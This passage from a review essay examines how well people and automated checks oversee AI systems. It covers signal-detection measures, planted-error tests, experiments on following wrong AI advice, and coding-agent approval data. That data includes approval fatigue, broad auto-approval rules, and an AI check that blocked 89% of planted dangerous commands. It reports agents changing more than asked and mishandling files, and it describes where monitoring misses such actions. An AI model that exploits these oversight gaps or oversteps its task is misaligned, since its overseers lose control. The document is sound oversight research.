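- For those who catch 13.6%, z(H) is −1.10 and z(F) is −1.88, so d′ is about 0.8 and c is 1.5.

Suppose the weaker group attends a course that warns them how dangerous AI agents are but does not teach them to recognise a dangerous action. They become more suspicious, and c falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, so lowering c by 1 adds 1 to both z(H) and z(F). Since d′ is the difference between the two, it stays at about 0.8.

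The group now catches 46% of harmful actions, and the organiser could truthfully report that detection had more than tripled. But the reviewers also reject 19% of good actions, nearly 1,900, up from about 300. If they had learned to recognise harmful actions, they could have caught 46% while still rejecting only 3% of good ones, and d′ would have risen to about 1.8. Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile. After the course, the reviewers reject about 1,560 more good actions and catch about three more harmful ones, which is well worthwhile if each of those three would have wiped a company's database.

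This distinction matters in research on Bad News, a game that aims to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with some selections of posts, a shift in players' threshold alone could make the game look beneficial. *Re-examining the bad news game* found that Indian participants were not significantly better at telling true headlines from fake ones after playing than before. By contrast, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports that Bad Vaxx, a similar game about vaccine misinformation, improved discrimination across three randomised trials with 2,326 people. None of these studies tested people who review AI outputs.

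The design of an AI tool can also shift the threshold. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present than people working without AI, but d′ did not differ significantly between the two groups. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on c, so expertise may not protect people against this kind of shift.

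A low d′ can result from what the reviewer is shown as well as from her skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between whether the signs of a problem are available to a reviewer and whether she can detect them. If an approval prompt hides what a command does, even an excellent programmer will have a low d′. Changing the prompt would then help more than training her.

Comparing d′ and c across studies also requires care, because researchers define a "hit" differently. Pearson and colleagues counted a correct answer after correct guidance as a hit and a wrong answer after wrong guidance as a false alarm, so in both cases the participant had followed the guidance. They interpreted their c of −0.28 as a tendency to call faces real, but under their definitions it indicates a readiness to follow the guidance. The sign would be reversed if rejecting the guidance were the positive response,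 as in the formulas above.

The formulas assume that impressions of good and bad outputs are equally spread out. If they are not, a change in threshold can also alter d′. The formulas also fail when H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the numerator of each rate and 1 to the denominator.

### Planting errors

An organisation can estimate H by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch. It cannot calculate H from its ordinary logs, because it does not know about the errors its reviewers missed. Planting errors also saves time. If ten in 10,000 actions are harmful, someone would have to search about 200,000 actions to find 200 natural examples.

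Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, or 30%. The 95% margin of error is

**±1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n)**

where n is the number of planted errors. Here it comes to about ±6 percentage points, so the true detection rate plausibly lies between 24% and 36%. Halving the margin would take 800 planted errors. The calculation also treats each error as an independent test. If ten reviewers saw 20 errors each, some would probably be much better than others, and the group's margin would be wider. For any one of those reviewers, the margin would be about ±20 points. A test of this size can therefore assess a team, but it says little about the individuals in it.

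A test that contains only planted errors gives a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects everything, so the test also has to measure how reviewers treat correct outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using five AI models as the reviewers. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The recommendations came with varying accounts of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked them. Across the five models, detection of the flawed recommendations stayed above 99%. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

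Chen and colleagues also recorded whether models that rejected a bad recommendation correctly named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, which they did in 98% of cases. The same check would be useful with people, because someone who rejects a payment for the wrong reason may approve the next bad one.

The result also depends on which errors the organisation plants. Chen and colleagues always gave the models the evidence that exposed the error, so the models' near-perfect detection does not show how they would handle hidden errors. Planting many errors can also inflate the result, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Adding 200 harmful actions to 10,000 would raise their share from 0.1% to about 2%, so the test would probably overstate people's everyday detection rate. Spreading the 200 over 200,000 actions would only double the share, but the results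 would take much longer to arrive.

Omission errors need a different test. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, point out that when a medical AI wrongly raises no alert, the clinician has no recommendation to accept or reject. They suggest that clinicians may take the missing alert as reassurance, and that checks designed for explicit recommendations would not help, but they have not tested this. A hospital could do so by removing a correct alert from a simulated case and seeing whether the clinician still finds the problem.

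### Comparing assumed and observed detection

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Employing reviewers or recording their approvals does not show that they have this impact. To find out whether it overtrusts its reviewers, an organisation has to compare the detection rate it assumes they achieve with the rate it observes.

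An organisation may never write down what share of harmful actions it assumes its reviewers catch, but its decisions imply a figure. Suppose a company deploys the agent on the understanding that no more than one harmful action will get through in every 10,000 actions. The agent proposes ten harmful actions in every 10,000, so the company is assuming that its reviewers catch at least 90% of them. If a test with planted errors finds that they catch only 30%, seven of the ten get through, and the company overestimates its reviewers by 60 percentage points. A test with 200 planted errors has a margin of ±6 points, which is too small to change that conclusion. However, the same test could not distinguish 30% from an assumed rate of 35%.

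The company also has to check its assumption about how often the agent proposes harmful actions. If it believes the agent proposes only two in every 10,000, a detection rate of 50% seems enough to let only one through. If the agent proposes ten instead, five get through, even though the company was right about its reviewers' detection rate. Incident reports may not reveal the mistake. Karraz and Shahin argue that when an AI fails to raise an alert and a clinician misses the diagnosis, the record shows only the clinician's omission.

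Testing the hypothesis of organisational overtrust and case-level scepticism requires both H and F. Suppose the company assumes its reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, but they reject 300 actions and catch only one or two of the ten harmful ones. Both halves of the hypothesis hold, since the company overtrusts its reviewers and the reviewers doubt many outputs. But the reviewers' scepticism offers little protection, because almost all the actions they reject are good.

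## Experiments on following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Experimenters choose which advice is wrong, so they can measure both H, the share of wrong advice that people reject, and F, the share of right advice that they reject. In most of these experiments, one person makes one decision at a time, and many of the experiments are in medicine.

### Wrong advice in medicine

A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, is still a useful benchmark for how far wrong advice can mislead experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

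Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

The study probably overstates how much wrong advice harms radiologists' performance in a clinic. It compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop in performance comes from losing the help of right advice, which radiologists working alone would not have had. The researchers also invented the AI's ratings, made 30% of them wrong in the main set and attached no consequences to the readings. However, a lower error rate would not necessarily make oversight safer, because the visual search experiments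 suggest that people are less alert to rare errors.

A smaller study in Sánchez's review did compare readers with and without AI and tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This supports Karraz and Shahin's suggestion that clinicians take a missing alert as reassurance. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic.

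A language model differs from these tools because a physician can question it, ignore it or never open it. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. As Sánchez reports, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's suggestions. One group was offered its ordinary suggestions, and the other was offered suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. The group offered the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately.

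The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by wrong AI advice. It doesn't show whether the training course helped them, because there was no untrained group to compare them with.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 medical trainees with 11 fully trained clinicians. Each participant read notes on four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined behaviour that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis.

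When the software was wrong, the trainees made the right decision in none of four cases and the trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, the trainees were correct in 11 of 16 cases and the trained clinicians in nine of 16. The trained clinicians had done better without the software, when they were correct in 15 of 22 cases. Leroy and colleagues conclude that experience protects people against wrong suggestions but can make them too sceptical of right ones.

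That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Clinicians made only ten decisions after seeing a wrong suggestion, all about the same two children. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Two of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who did not, a difference of one person.

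### Wrong advice in faces and puzzles

In Pearson and colleagues' experiment on real and synthetic faces, participants who believed their guidance came from an AI agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct suggestions and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues interpret the difference as strategic use, meaning people relied on the guidance when it was useful and disregarded it otherwise.

But people who ignored the guidance would also agree with more right suggestions than wrong ones, because people are usually right on their own. In the earlier research that supplied the faces, people working alone were correct about 67% of the time. At that rate, people ignoring the guidance would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct suggestions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have led participants to agree with about four more correct suggestions and about four more wrong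 ones. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 66%.

This is an estimate, since the 67% comes from different people. It suggests that the guidance had a modest influence and that participants were not good at telling when to follow it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much heavier reliance on a chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

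Some participants could ask a version of GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Another 238 could use the chatbot, and they answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they gave the same answer 79.8% of the time.

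The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given its wrong answer anyway. The change in accuracy gives a better estimate of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference to the other puzzles, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 puzzles on which people consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same reasoning, right advice led to about 46 more.

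People also had little sense of when they had gone wrong. Those with the chatbot were 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of its answers were false. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues found the same among clinicians, though with far fewer decisions.

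In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Incentives and feedback had a larger effect in the third experiment, where one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. People in this group overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%).

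In a signal detection analysis that treats an override as a rejection, d′ was about 0.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the group with payments and feedback, while the threshold c fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. The second group was mainly better at telling right advice from wrong, and only slightly more suspicious. This group still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the feedback.

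Shaw and Nave's participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. This is the opposite of what Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993, when people with more complacent attitudes caught more failures. The tasks were very different, however, because participants in the 1993 study had to watch a system, whereas Shaw and Nave's could choose how much to use it.

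### Right advice rejected

People can also fail to benefit from an AI that performs better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and limited others to conventional resources. According to Sánchez's account, 50 physicians took part, and the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

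Goh and colleagues propose that the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The physicians may also have asked the model poor questions and never received the suggestions that would have helped. The trial did not measure which happened, so it shows a missed benefit but does not establish algorithm aversion. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a better one might give advice that is easier to use or harder to check.

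In their West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues set out to measure both errors in the same people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy identified aeroplanes in drawings as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

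Each participant saw ten aeroplanes, five easier and five harder. Some of the harder ones had a key feature hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues therefore used only the easier aeroplanes to measure the two errors. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

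At face value, the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms. Both comparisons depend on which trials are in the denominator and what counts as rejecting advice.

Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But their percentages are based on too many trials to include only those cases, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. The cadets saw 1,180 easier aeroplanes in total, and about four in nine of these, or roughly 524, came with AI advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include all the AI advice on easier aeroplanes, whether right or wrong and whether or not it contradicted the first answer.

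In the separate analysis of wrong-advice trials, the predicted rate was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The gap between the groups remains, so the finding about automation bias still holds with this denominator.

The finding about aversion is much less secure. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. If they applied that definition to all 516 trials, as the counts suggest, the coding works like this:

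| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Coded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Right | Right | Algorithm aversion |

A cadet who identifies an aeroplane correctly, sees that the AI gave the same answer and keeps her own would count as averse to algorithms, and one who makes the same mistake as the AI would count as having correctly rejected its advice.

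The practice round, in which the cadets identified 77% of aeroplanes correctly, gives an idea of how much this could matter. If they did equally well in the experiment, and about half of the 516 trials contained right advice, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of those 258 trials, so at most about 59 of the 229 decisions coded as aversion could be real rejections. The public scored 52% in practice, so by the same calculation up to about 380 of their 718 decisions coded as aversion could be real rejections. These figures are rough, because the practice round had no time limit, but they suggest that the coding exaggerates aversion in both groups, especially among the cadets.

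Groups that rarely change their answers would also look alike on this measure. If nobody ever changed an answer, every trial with right advice would count as aversion, and any group would score about 50%. Both groups changed their answers so rarely that they scored near that figure. Kahn and colleagues also report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but that comparison has the same problem.

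### Why one error can fall without the other

Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to show less aversion, because military training emphasises using decision-support systems. They conclude that following wrong advice and rejecting right advice may have different causes, so training that reduces one error won't necessarily reduce the other. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

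The cadets did better than the public in the practice task, which should help people both to recognise wrong advice and to accept right advice. They were also more reluctant to change their minds, and switched answers only a little over half as often as the public. That reluctance protects people from wrong advice but makes them more likely to reject right advice. Together, the two differences could reduce automation bias but leave aversion unchanged, because their effects on aversion could offset each other. However, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so this explanation remains speculative.

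There is good reason to expect the two errors to vary independently, although the West Point figures cannot establish that they do. A change in c alone makes one error rarer and the other more common, while a change in d′ alone makes both rarer or both more common. If cadets accepted 8.3% of wrong advice and the public 18.2%, and both groups rejected right advice equally often, the cadets would be better at telling wrong advice from right (d′ about 0.5 higher) and slightly readier to reject advice in general (c about 0.2 lower).

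In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payments and feedback reduced both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In the autism study, the trained clinicians resisted wrong suggestions more than the trainees did but made less use of right ones, though on very few decisions. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people overturned a recognition system's correct matches and let its mistakes stand, and so did worse with the system than it did alone. An organisation that finds its staff making one of these errors therefore cannot assume that they don't make the other.

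### Knowing about AI and seeing it fail

The members of the public in the West Point comparison came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them the aeroplane task. Horowitz and Kahn proposed that people who know nothing about AI tend to dismiss it, people who know a little tend to trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

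The results followed that curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off at higher levels of background. Experiments may disagree about whether people trust AI too much or too little partly because they recruit people from different parts of the curve.

However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following individuals as they learned. The high end of the AI background scale also contains few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, although the scale also measured familiarity and experience. The later West Point analysis found no significant effect of AI background on following wrong advice, but it tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve.

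If the curve is right, a short course could move people from ignorance into overconfidence. That would fit the trial by Qazi and colleagues, whose physicians had 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that this happened. The cadets had more AI background than the public and followed wrong advice less often. But the two groups also differed in many other ways, including nationality, sex and military training, and chatbots became widespread in the three years between the surveys.

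What people have seen an AI do may affect their reliance on it as much as what they know about it. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts and seeing it err. They often preferred a human forecaster even after seeing the algorithm do better.

People may stop using a system when they notice its errors but keep relying on it when they don't. This could explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' results differ from those of Shaw and Nave, whose participants followed wrong advice from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants never found out that the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the chatbot explained false answers as fluently as true ones. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could plainly see the algorithm's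 errors.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment partly tests this, because one group was told after every puzzle whether the chatbot had been wrong. These participants became more selective without rejecting more of its right answers, which suggests that people can see an AI's errors without rejecting all its advice. But the override rates cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, so they don't show whether anyone stopped using it after one bad answer. Dietvorst and colleagues observed similar behaviour.

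The same reviewer could be both too sceptical and too trusting of an AI tool, because some errors are easier to see than others. Clumsy sentences in a draft reply to a patient are obvious, and a few of them might persuade a physician that the tool is poor. A wrong dose in a well-written paragraph is harder to see. She could end up rewriting good drafts while still sending some that contain a wrong dose.

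### Experts who thought they were correcting an AI

Experts may also treat a mistake differently because a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, believed an AI had given the mark, and the rest believed a colleague had.

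The mark was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list told the teachers which of the five answers were correct, so they needed only simple arithmetic to find the error. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up about 1.6 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.4 for those who thought it came from a human. Goulas and colleagues report this as a 22% increase, based on a regression estimate of 0.3 points. The simple averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

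The label had a smaller effect than the mark itself. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be three points from the fair one, so an average gap of 1.4 means nearly half of the error remained even when the mark supposedly came from a colleague. Some teachers may have had their own views about what the exercise deserved. Still, they could see exactly which answers were right, and they gave considerable weight to a mark that contradicted those answers.

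Other experiments also find that people defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. In one that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sources either, and the cadets responded more to whether their adviser was well tested than to whether it was human. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to rely on advice, and any special trust in machines may add a smaller effect in some situations.

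Teachers let more of the AI's harsh mark stand than the human colleague's, even though on average they rated the AI well below the colleague, including on ability and fairness. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this effect to how teachers perceived the AI's ability and responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with its lower ratings. Teachers also gave those ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most, yet a school would naturally choose them to supervise such a system.

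The direction of the error also matters when measuring oversight. A school that averaged corrections to harsh and lenient marks together would understate the label's effect on students whose marks were too low. An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers would need to plant them in both directions.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents the experiment as evidence of how expert oversight "performs in practice". The participants were practising teachers, but each reviewed a single invented exercise in an online survey, and no student's grade depended on it. With a real class, a teacher might check more carefully because she knows the students, or less carefully because she has 120 exercises to mark.

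### From individual experiments to organisations

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says that Shaw and Nave's results "carry significant implications for anyone managing people". That may be true, but none of these experiments examined how managers decide whether to deploy a system or how much checking to fund.

The results can support deploying a system even if people usually follow its errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, since 0.36 × 71.0% + 0.64 × 31.5% is about 46%, the score of people working alone. The chatbot could be less accurate than its users and still help them on average, because much of its wrong advice would go to people who would have been wrong without it. This assumes that people would respond the same way if the chatbot's error rate changed, and that all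 mistakes are equally serious.

A manager could introduce the chatbot because it improved average results without overtrusting it, even though staff who asked for its answers followed four-fifths of the wrong ones. But she would be overtrusting her staff if she took the better average as proof that they were catching its mistakes. The experiments measure how often staff catch these mistakes, but they include no managers, so they can't show whether managers overestimate this.

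Experimenters also decide how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong 30% of the time in the main mammography set and about half the time in the face and puzzle experiments, because studying rarer errors would have required far more participants. An organisation would probably not keep a system that erred this often for long. The acceptance rates therefore may not hold for a system that errs once in a hundred cases.

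The experiments are also short. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the puzzle solvers answered seven questions. Employees who use a system for months may learn which outputs to doubt, or may stop checking because nothing seems to go wrong. An experiment in which 1,053 testers approved or refused an AI agent's actions is closer to ordinary work, but like the others it examines what reviewers do, not what their employer believes about them.

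Individual reviewers cannot easily supply the missing information. Sánchez points out that clinicians see a system's alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well it performs across a hospital. Someone has to collect the cases, and the organisation decides whether that happens.

Organisations also shape the behaviour that these experiments attribute to individuals. Kahn and colleagues note that standard operating procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A soldier who followed them would accept wrong advice because of a decision by senior commanders, not because of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Experimenters could give some managers a measured detection rate for their reviewers, leave others to guess it, and compare how much checking each group pays for.

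## What people approve, reject and interrupt when they use AI agents

Software developers who work with AI agents accept or refuse the agents' proposals all day, and the companies that sell the agents can record these decisions. A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer. The developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. Most of the usage data come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

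A developer can object to an agent's work at several points. A permission prompt pauses the agent before a single action, such as running a script, until the developer approves or rejects it. A plan for approval describes what the agent will do before it starts work. An interruption happens when the developer dislikes what the agent is doing and stops it. The agent waits for an answer to a prompt or a plan, but an interruption requires the developer to be watching.

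*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's default until August 2026, which let it read files freely but required explicit approval to edit them or run commands. Developers could switch off the approval prompts for certain commands or altogether. Checking the finished code does not replace the prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

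### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 to see how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, with no prompts at all, in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

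Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users oversee agents, rather than as the automation complacency that the rise in auto-approval alone might suggest. Newcomers who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The shift to auto-approval probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose auto-approved sessions and other sessions each have a fixed interruption rate and similar numbers of turns. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval doubles from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest, a gap that is hard to believe. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also have better instincts for when to step in, but acknowledges that they may instead take on harder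 tasks, which need more human input. Newcomers may approve each step partly because that is the default setting.

The most experienced users may have differed from the others from the start. Reaching 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in mid-February takes about five sessions a day.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. They interrupted in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Users can also be justified in intervening less. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

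The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues gives some support to both interpretations. 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review when a prompt appeared, and they showed no significant tendency to compensate with other safeguards. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had asked (51%). Only 34% reported stepping in because of a risky or destructive command.

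Experienced users may therefore be vigilant about some errors and complacent about others. A developer who watches the agent can notice when it misunderstands the task and correct it, and she can usually undo changes to code. But a command that wipes a database may finish before she can interrupt it.

People usually object after an agent has finished a turn rather than interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on 45.7%, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. The developers were early adopters, and a language model identified the objections. Still, people who object to nearly half of an agent's turns are not complacent about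 the quality of its work. Because most of their objections come after the turn, they can get a badly written function fixed but can't prevent the agent from deleting data.

### Approval fatigue

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts and described approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

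The 97% does not prove fatigue, because nearly all the prompts may have been harmless. It also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let some commands through automatically. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them users had let actions through without a prompt.

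Developers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

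Yet 62.6% of all survey respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem much less likely to approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference was not significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents.

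Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

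Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to see it late, and they might have missed it whenever it appeared.

The 13.6% may also be too low for developers at work. The testers were not working on their own code, and approving the command could not damage anything they cared about. In the checking model, this makes L, the loss from a missed error, close to zero. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline.

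In another experiment, people refused far more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, and people who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of these. They had an easier task than Anthropic's testers because unwanted actions were common, the day was short, and they had just practised judging examples.

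Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. A second group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw about 11 prompts rather than 18 but stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this after only 11 prompts, so people must also approve unwanted actions for other reasons.

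### An automated check in place of the reviewer

Anthropic published its tester study to justify changing the product. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans defaulted to auto mode, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, since business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more code submissions.

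In the first version, described in Anthropic's engineering post, reading files and editing code within the project needed no review. For riskier actions, a quick first pass flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsidered whatever was flagged. The reviewing model saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence it. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

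The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check stopped and how many only the tester stopped, so the numbers stopped by both and by neither can be calculated.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

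Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. A company whose staff behaved like these testers would gain very little by keeping manual approval as a second safeguard.

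However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless ones. The first version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

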